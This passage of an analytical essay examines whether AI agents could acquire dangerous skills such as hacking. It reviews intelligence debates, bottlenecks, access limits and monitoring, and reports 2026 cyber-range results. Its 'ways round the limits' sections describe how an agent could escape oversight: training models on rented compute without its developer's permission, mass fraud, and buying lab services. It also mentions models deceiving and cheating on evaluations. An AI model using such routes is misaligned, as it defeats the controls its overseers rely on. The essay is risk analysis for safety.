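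The theorem is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because it gives every possible problem equal weight, and nobody faces problems in those proportions. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no answer to each string of 20 bits must cover 1,048,576 strings, so there are 2^1,048,576 such rules. Fewer than 2^1,000 of them can be computed by a program shorter than 1,000 bits. Almost all of the rules in the theorem's average are therefore patternless, and no learner could predict them.

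Real tasks share much of their structure. Someone who has spent years repairing web servers has a head start in breaking into them, because both jobs depend on how the same software behaves. The theorem is compatible with one learner being the best available at every task anyone cares about. But it does show that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, and that assumptions suited to software may not suit virology as well.

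Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should beat a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, because that system will have next to none for each. They note that training on several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure but can do harm when they compete for room in the same network. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a successful specialist, and doubt that a system built both to do that and to fold laundry would match it.

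That may well be true, but the claim about dangerous skills concerns a finite list, not infinitely many skills, and an agent may need only one of them at a time. An agent that can run AlphaFold also doesn't have to outperform it.

### Specialised humans and adaptable machines

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, also reject the premise that humans are generally intelligent. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and that we think he is because we compare him with other people. In their view, we are specialists in the tasks that mattered to our evolution, and we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

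Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Like Ruthenis, they appeal to what is possible in principle, and the paper gives a similar answer, that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have.

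The paper denies that people are general, but it sets a goal for AI that is more ambitious than human generality. The goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of progress is how quickly the system learns new skills. Supporters of this goal consider a checklist of abilities hopeless because the list would never end.

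Such a system would make the weak form of the claim true for every human skill, including hacking and AI design. If it learned quickly enough, it would also come close to making the strong form true. An agent could therefore acquire missing skills even if general intelligence does not exist, and the disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about what to call such a system.

The paper is more sceptical about today's language models. A model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and one of LeCun's arguments is that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an agent would have about one chance in 22,000 of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the result. A coding agent can run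 its program, see that it fails, and fix it. Agents already complete tasks of several hours, which they could hardly do if their mistakes always accumulated in this way.

### How much of ability is accumulated content

Hanson has a different reason to doubt that one good learner could quickly learn everything it lacks. He thinks ability consists mostly of content, meaning a vast stock of particular facts, methods and small improvements, and that clever new designs for a mind add relatively little. He and Yudkowsky debated this online in 2008 and in person in 2011.

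*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these exchanges. One of Hanson's main cases is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build even better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a good enough loop of self-improvement could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team had an excellent start. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more big ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

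Yudkowsky answers that the feedback loop in Engelbart's team was too weak. He attaches most importance to how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it, and thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better mouse makes a programmer a little faster, but an AI system that improves its own methods of thinking might gain much more from each round of improvement.

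In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the live debate, Hanson agreed that superintelligent machines would eventually exist but expected their abilities to come mainly from content and computing power. He explained Yudkowsky's evidence from humans differently, attributing our lead over chimpanzees to language and accumulated culture rather than a redesigned brain. He also suggested that scores on different tests might correlate because people with one valued ability tend to have children with people who have another.

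*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* compares the debate with what happened over roughly the next fifteen years. Hanson had admired Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand. Cyc now holds 25 million such statements, and language models outperform it at nearly everything, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But Yudkowsky also guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and he greatly underestimated how much computing power progress would take.

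The evidence on content is mixed. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human Go players in 2017 without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated expertise could be worth very little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools that do without such content. But DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, a much messier game, started from records of human play, and GPT-4 needed to train on a significant fraction of everything people have written.

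Hanson seems to have been right that broad ability requires a huge amount of content. However, he expected that people would have to add much of it piece by piece, whereas one fairly simple kind of network turned out to be able to learn it from text by one general procedure. This makes his argument less reassuring about hacking, though it weakens the argument less for skills whose content is tacit or secret.

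### Uneven abilities

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we shouldn't rank AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Since there are very many goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, any overall score is partly arbitrary. One formula might rate one system well above another, and an equally sensible formula might reverse the order.

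They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks alongside failures that hardly any person would make. A generally excellent image classifier can still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People make comparable mistakes with optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack intelligence.

On this view, one test result is weak evidence of a system's other abilities. A model may prove difficult theorems but be unable to keep a copy of itself running, or be a formidable hacker despite miscounting the letters in a word. Safety testers therefore have to test each dangerous skill directly, rather than infer its presence from a general score or its absence from simple mistakes.

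This is a good argument against assuming that a capable agent already has every skill. It has less force against the claim that such an agent could acquire the missing ones, because an uneven profile shows only what the agent can do at one time. A student who has studied only chemistry also has a very uneven profile, but may learn the missing history within a year. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves count success after several attempts as a form of intelligence. Finding out how long a gap will last would require watching the agent try to close it.

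### When learning is a service that an agent can use

Drexler accepts that AI services can include developing new services, and he thinks this is what general intelligence means in such a system. This is a problem for anyone who uses his distinction between learning and doing to argue that agents can't acquire missing skills.

Suppose an agent needs to recognise faces but can't. It sends a request to a development service, which gathers pictures, trains and tests a model, and gives the agent access to it. The agent can now find a particular person in a crowd, although its weights haven't changed and no single piece of software has both learned and done the work. It has acquired the skill, because what an agent can do includes what it can do with its tools. So even the strong form of the claim is compatible with learning being separate from doing.

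Separating learning from doing creates a place to intervene. The agent has to request the new skill, and whoever runs the service can examine the request, charge for it or refuse. Drexler's list of services includes security specialists, critics and testing before release. If training takes one day and the review takes thirty, the time T needed to acquire the skill is 31 days, and the operators have a month to refuse the request.

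Such checks take time, so developers may be tempted to drop them. Peter McCluskey, another early reader whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, thought that if AI systems were searching for a cure for cancer, having people approve each narrower goal might delay the cure by anywhere from hours to months. He found it unsettling how close this came to a strong incentive to use a single agent instead. Shah expected that a single integrated agent, once someone could build it, would outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Hanson was less convinced. Firms tend to make something themselves, rather than buy it from others, only when the work needs close coordination or is hard to put into a contract, and he saw no good reason to assume that AI would be so different.

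Even if Hanson is right about the market, the checks work only when somebody other than the agent controls the development service. An agent that depends on its developer's training system has to get the developer's permission or find a way to train without it. But an agent with money and an internet connection might download an open model, rent a computer and do the training there. Learning and doing would still be separate in Drexler's sense, but the agent would control both.

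## The view that the limits lie outside the agent

Some writers accept that AI agents may become excellent learners but doubt that they could acquire any skill they like, because much of what an agent needs belongs to other people or takes a fixed amount of time. For example, renting a computer takes money, an account and often proof of who is paying, and an agent doesn't get these just by being a good learner.

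Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it. They also expect its capabilities to increase indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

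They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop in which a better system produced better data, which then improved the system. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where safety limited how much driving developers could add in each round. A better learning algorithm would have helped, but nobody would have allowed an unsafe system to drive a million cars so that it could learn from the crashes.

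Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. For people to lose control, AI systems must become very capable and then turn that capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent the second step with ordinary methods such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. Many people who worry about superintelligence think nobody could prevent it, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. In a follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system can't remove external limits by improving its own design.

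Their estimate of decades is for how long organisations take to adopt AI, so it doesn't apply to how quickly an agent can acquire a missing skill. A hospital may need twenty years to reorganise its work around AI, but an agent could learn to break into the hospital's computers without the hospital adopting anything. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. Their argument about slow feedback and restricted access does apply to missing skills.

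### Bottlenecks, access and observation

To acquire a skill on demand, an agent needs information, feedback, computing power or equipment, time, and freedom from interference. Three kinds of outside limit can stop it, and each removes different things from this list.

A bottleneck is a step that stays slow however fast the agent thinks, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, queuing for scarce computing power or collecting rare data. Slow experiments delay feedback and rare data leave the agent short of information, so bottlenecks increase T, the time the agent needs to gain the skill.

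Access limits concern things that exist but that somebody has to provide or permit, such as accounts, money, proof of identity, laboratory equipment and permission to use a system. They mainly deprive the agent of computing power or equipment, but also of information behind a login. If the agent can't get access, T is infinite for that route, even if the agent could otherwise learn the skill in an afternoon.

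Observation means that people or monitoring software notice what the agent is doing and respond. It removes the last item, being left alone, and works by shortening D, the time until the agent must use the skill or somebody stops it. Someone has to be watching and able to act, because an alert that nobody reads doesn't shorten D.

### How much a slow step costs

Suppose an agent does a share p of some project s times faster than before, and the rest takes as long as ever. If the project originally took one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p/s for the faster part. So:

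speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of the work in a two-year project becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original time, or five months. That is a speed-up of only about 4.8 times. Making that 80% infinitely fast would save just six more days. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point about self-improving AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

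Five months may still be too fast for the people who have to respond. Suppose a government needs a year to pass a rule that would stop the project. The rule would have come in time when the project took two years, but now the project finishes seven months before the rule, even though the bottleneck still removes nearly all of the agent's hundredfold advantage.

The result is very sensitive to p. If 99% of the work becomes 100 times faster, the same two-year project takes about two weeks. Practising break-ins on one's own machines may be close to this case, since nearly all of it happens on a computer, but learning to grow a virus is probably far from it.

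AI development gives a rough real example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites a METR estimate that the company's benchmark scores improved in one year by about as much as they would previously have improved in two. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty, which would mean that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If shipping eight times the code means that coding goes eight times as fast, the formula gives a p of about one half. The other half of the work would then keep the total speed-up below two, however fast coding became.

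That ceiling disappears if AI also takes over the other half, as the podcaster Patel (2026) expects in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and then to compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

Narayanan disagreed with forecasts of this kind in a September 2026 note. He expects that AI will eventually do any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will still do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to check what the AI is doing. However, he thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people could upset the balance, and he would regulate such loops. According to a footnote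 in the earlier guide, the whole normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

The two camps are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, denies that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. If AI did come to automate its own development, Narayanan and Kapoor would be less confident, but would still expect slow experiments and human institutions to hold it back.

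### An explosion of intelligence and a single missing skill

Bottlenecks are one of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes vastly more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, which he doesn't think their defenders have provided.

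Thorstad's other reasons concern why rapid growth usually slows. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Growth also meets physical limits, such as the heat that densely packed computer chips give off. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

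These are serious objections to predictions of a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but an agent that lacks one skill may not need nearly so large an increase. To hack as well as a good human hacker, it has to learn things that people already know, so it doesn't matter much that new ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. It is also possible to doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect rapid progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, yet he expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

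*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an assessment of recent criticism by philosophers, similarly rates the most extreme scenarios as very unlikely but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change models' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Ways round the limits

The bottleneck formula assumes that the agent has to go through the same steps as before. But an agent might replace a slow step with a faster one or use a different route. If it can't collect enough data to train a model to find software flaws, it might download a program that already finds them. An agent needs only one route to work, so T for a skill is the time taken by the fastest route available to the agent. Showing that a skill is out of reach therefore requires showing that every route is too slow or closed.

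Simulation can replace slow experiments when it behaves like the real thing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate large numbers of mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and use them as training data. This approach also suits hacking, since an agent can practise on its own machines.

Simulation works less well for living cells and for the markets and politics that Reed had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly "predicting" sepsis that doctors had already spotted. An agent that practises on records can make the same kind of mistake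 and may not find out until it tries the skill for real.

Running many copies of an agent at once helps when the work divides into parts. In May 2026, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with colleagues in their newsletter, point out that the "single prompt" behind this project was many thousands of lines long, and that Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing code. Simple operating systems are also common student projects. The group still counts the project as further evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

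Copies of the agent can also run ten week-long experiments in the same week, provided that none depends on another's result. But the agent then needs ten sets of equipment, so it is limited by access to equipment rather than by time. It also uses more computing power and leaves more traces that somebody could notice.

**Buying a service** involves a similar exchange. An agent without a laboratory could pay one to do the work, but it would need money and a supplier willing to take the order. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen checks of this kind in biology by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. Such checks are limited because each supplier sees only part of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about AI models, arguing that a model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing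 or for fraud. A human contractor who does one harmless-looking part of a job may also not know what the whole job is for.

**Persuading people** could give an agent access to accounts and places it can't get into by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by tests in which people had little to lose, such as one where the cost was giving a £20 bonus to charity.

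Their prediction may be right, but an agent doesn't need superhuman persuasion if ordinary fraud is enough. If one person in a thousand would do what the agent asks, and it contacts 5,000 people independently, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. But if one person in a hundred reports the message, the agent should expect about 50 reports, so getting round the access limit this way makes it much easier to observe. An agent could avoid some of this exposure by paying people a fair price for innocent-looking work, which isn't against their interests.

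For skills that need more than a computer, substitution often replaces one outside limit with another. That may still be enough for the agent if the new limit is weaker, for example if a supplier doesn't check the orders it receives.

### Access that people grant for ordinary work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have done well in less critical work. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could do anything more consequential. They also recommend "least privilege", the security principle of giving each system only the access its task requires.

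But some tasks require broad access. A coding agent may need a command line, an internet connection and permission to install and run programs, which are also most of what it would need to practise hacking. Least privilege can keep such an agent out of the payroll system, but it can't remove the tools the agent needs for its work. The problem is most serious at AI companies. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. An agent doing that work is already close to the software and computers that self-improvement would require.

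Good behaviour in earlier jobs is also limited evidence. It may show that an agent is reliable at those jobs, but not what else it could learn with the same access. The agent might also behave well only until it gained more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and add several layers of defence.

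Even careful developers don't control all the access that agents get. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons hard to build, and that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Anyone who runs such a model can give it money, accounts and computers. The strong form of the claim requires the agent to manage without help, so this wouldn't satisfy it. But it does mean that access limits protect much better against unaided agents than against agents with a human accomplice.

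Access limits look weak for hacking, since ordinary programming work already provides most of what an agent needs. They look stronger for skills that require something few jobs involve, such as samples of a dangerous virus or a very large computing cluster.

### Where the three views part

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Drexler, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI systems may become far more capable. They disagree, or would give different weight to the answers, on several questions of fact:

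1. Does general training produce dangerous skills that nobody trained for, or do developers have to build each skill separately?
2. How much can an agent whose weights are fixed learn while it works, and does it keep what it learns?
3. Can an agent train a missing skill into a model with data and computing power that it obtains for itself?
4. Can an agent get the money, accounts and machines it needs to keep copies of itself running, including when it has to pass identity checks?
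5. For each dangerous skill, how much of the learning can happen on a computer, and how much depends on slow experiments or on tacit knowledge?
6. Would anyone notice an agent acquiring a skill, and could they stop it before it finished?

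## Hacking: did a dangerous skill appear without being trained?

If general training can produce a dangerous skill that nobody meant to teach, hacking is the most likely example, because it overlaps heavily with programming, which developers train models heavily to do. One company has also said publicly that its model learned to hack this way.

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Instead, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic said that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability followed from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. DeepLearning.AI's news item *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that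 Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. The difference matters because a model can learn a lot about software flaws from ordinary debugging exercises, even if nobody intends to teach it to hack.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on hacking directly, perhaps for the first time on a large scale. This is a guess from outside the company, but a reasonable one. Anthropic would have used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to break into a practice machine, software checks whether it got in, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Hacking suits this method because there is plenty of real software to practise on. Anthropic already had isolated practice machines for training its coding agents, and it could have turned the hacking tests from its safety evaluations into exercises.

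A model that never succeeds gets no reward, though, so it has nothing to learn from. Under the rival explanation, Mythos Preview could learn because its general coding ability let it succeed occasionally from the start. General competence therefore plays a large part in both explanations. They differ on whether it was enough or whether the developer also had to train the skill on purpose.

If hacking needs its own training, a company can skip that training and still build an excellent AI programmer. Otherwise, every company that builds an excellent AI programmer will also get one that can hack.

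### How large the jump was

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was two to three months ahead.

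The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into something an attacker can use. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program.

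The results on exploits are clearer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new benchmarks built mainly by university researchers. The first has 898 flaws that developers had already repaired. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so in 15. The second has 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview was able to run code of its choosing in 21 cases, and no other model did this in the standard set-up. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the outside researchers who built the browser benchmark checked the results on it.

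Exercises of this kind test one part of an attack at a time. To test whole attacks, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must attack from start to finish. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

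It could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes would still appear more than a third of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes real improvement more likely, but that improvement came from the developer's work, as it did with GPT-5's successors.

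Both ranges were also easy targets in some respects, because the agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. However, each attempt was cheap. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a run that long at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model that anyone can download.

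### What each explanation predicts

If hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, it should closely track general ability. Any developer's model that matches Mythos Preview at coding and reasoning should hack about as well, and a model six months behind in general ability should be about six months behind in hacking. If hacking skill comes mainly from targeted training, it should track general ability less closely. A developer's hacking scores should rise more than its other scores when it starts training the skill, and a rival with a less capable model should be able to catch up in hacking alone.

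Both explanations predict that other companies would soon match Mythos Preview, so OpenAI's success in doing so is weak evidence for either. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Axios that this would take 6 to 18 months, but OpenAI did it in less than five. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the browser-engine benchmark. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not explain how Astra gained the skill.

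The April jump in hacking seems to have been about as large as the jump in general capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that, on Epoch AI's index of general capability, Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of ordinary progress in two. That would put it over six months ahead in general capability, close to its seven-month lead in hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports a leap on many benchmarks. A likely cause of both jumps is that Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, as *Claude Mythos #3* notes.

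This fits the by-product explanation well but doesn't prove it. The two estimates may use different baselines, and with a confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, targeted training could have added several months. Anthropic's published scores also improved most in hacking, then in software engineering, and less in most other areas. Deliberate training on hacking would produce this pattern, but training mainly on coding might too, because hacking is one of the skills most closely related to coding.

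GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, provides another test of the by-product explanation. AISI found that it was about four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the ranges. CAISI, an AI testing centre in the US government, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind in general. Its lag in hacking was therefore similar to its general lag, roughly as the by-product explanation predicts.

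GLM-5.2 may not be independent evidence, though. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suspects Z.ai trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, GLM-5.2 could have inherited its balance of abilities from those models, including any skills they gained from hacking exercises in training. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

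Hacking and general programming have also improved at similar speeds. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period. We would expect similar rates if hacking improved as a by-product of better programming, but also if developers had been training both.

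The best evidence against a single underlying ability is that some hacking skills have improved much more than others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, scores several of these skills separately. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). If general progress improved every related skill, it should have improved evasion too. Perhaps evasion is harder to train, because a program can immediately check whether an exploit works, while practising evasion requires a realistic defender.

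The evidence favours a mixture of general progress and targeted training. Hacking skill has tracked general ability so closely that general progress, especially in programming, probably accounts for most of the improvement. But targeted training may well have added to it, and the flat score for evasion suggests that some parts of hacking don't improve with general ability alone. A developer could settle the question by training two copies of the same base model, one of them without any security exercises, and comparing the results, but nobody outside Anthropic can run that experiment on Mythos Preview.

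Even decisive evidence for the by-product explanation would give only limited support to the idea that very different skills share a common core, because programming and hacking are similar skills. Going from one to the other is more like Yudkowsky's example of going from driving blue cars to driving red ones than like going from programming to virology.

### A network with no planted weakness

By late 2026 the earlier ranges were too easy to distinguish between the best models, so AISI spent five months building a harder one. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Designers had planted flaws in the earlier ranges for the agent to find, but according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026),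 Zero Energy had no intentionally planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the technology journalist Vishal Mathur reports the results that AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

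Those conditions favoured the attacker:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for the attack or responding to it.
- An error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start, although they still had no login credentials.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

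The National Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Irregular's tests support his caution, since GPT-6 Astra had no success against their fully hardened targets. But Haigh also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. He expects open models to reach comparable abilities during 2027.

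How the models succeeded is more relevant to skill acquisition than the fact that they did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It had also cut off internet access, so the models couldn't look up a solution or download a better tool, and had to work out what they lacked using only their training and the network.

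The attack took a few hours to a few days. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A security team that shut the attack down after 24 hours would have stopped a typical GPT-6 Astra run but not a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

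The close connection between hacking and general ability is part of a wider pattern. Suppose we draw up a table of test scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Models that do well in one column tend to do well in the others, even where the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists explain the same pattern in people, such as Spearman's correlation between school marks, with a "general factor", a single underlying level of ability. The simplest version of the model is:

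x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score of model i on test j, and g_i is that model's general level. The loading λ_j measures how strongly scores on test j depend on the general level, and e_ij is everything specific to that model on that test, including luck. If we rescale the scores and the general level to have a variance of 1, the general level explains λ_j² of the variance in scores on test j and leaves 1 − λ_j² unexplained.

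Recent studies find a very strong general factor in language models' test scores. Researchers often look for it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a combination that captures 79.4% of the variation, or about 9.5 tests' worth out of 12. Random numbers would seldom give more than 1.8 tests' worth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five tests, reports 90%, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. A further 7% separates coding and simple arithmetic from harder mathematics and science, so there is still a small difference between carrying out a task and reasoning about it.

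The tests may overlap more than they appear to. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks, but treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers choose. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three related abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

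Cheating could also make scores rise together, because a model that is good at finding loopholes can exploit them on many tests. AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Creative skills seem to share a common factor beyond general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains across 83 models and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. Controlling for general capability reduced this only to 76.8%. Hacking skills might share a similar factor, in which case training one hacking skill would tend to improve several others. However, the flat scores for evasion are evidence against a very strong factor.

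How strongly hacking depends on the general factor is less clear. The five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, so the 90% figure may not apply to hacking. GLM-5.2's results and the similar doubling times suggest that the dependence is strong but don't measure it.

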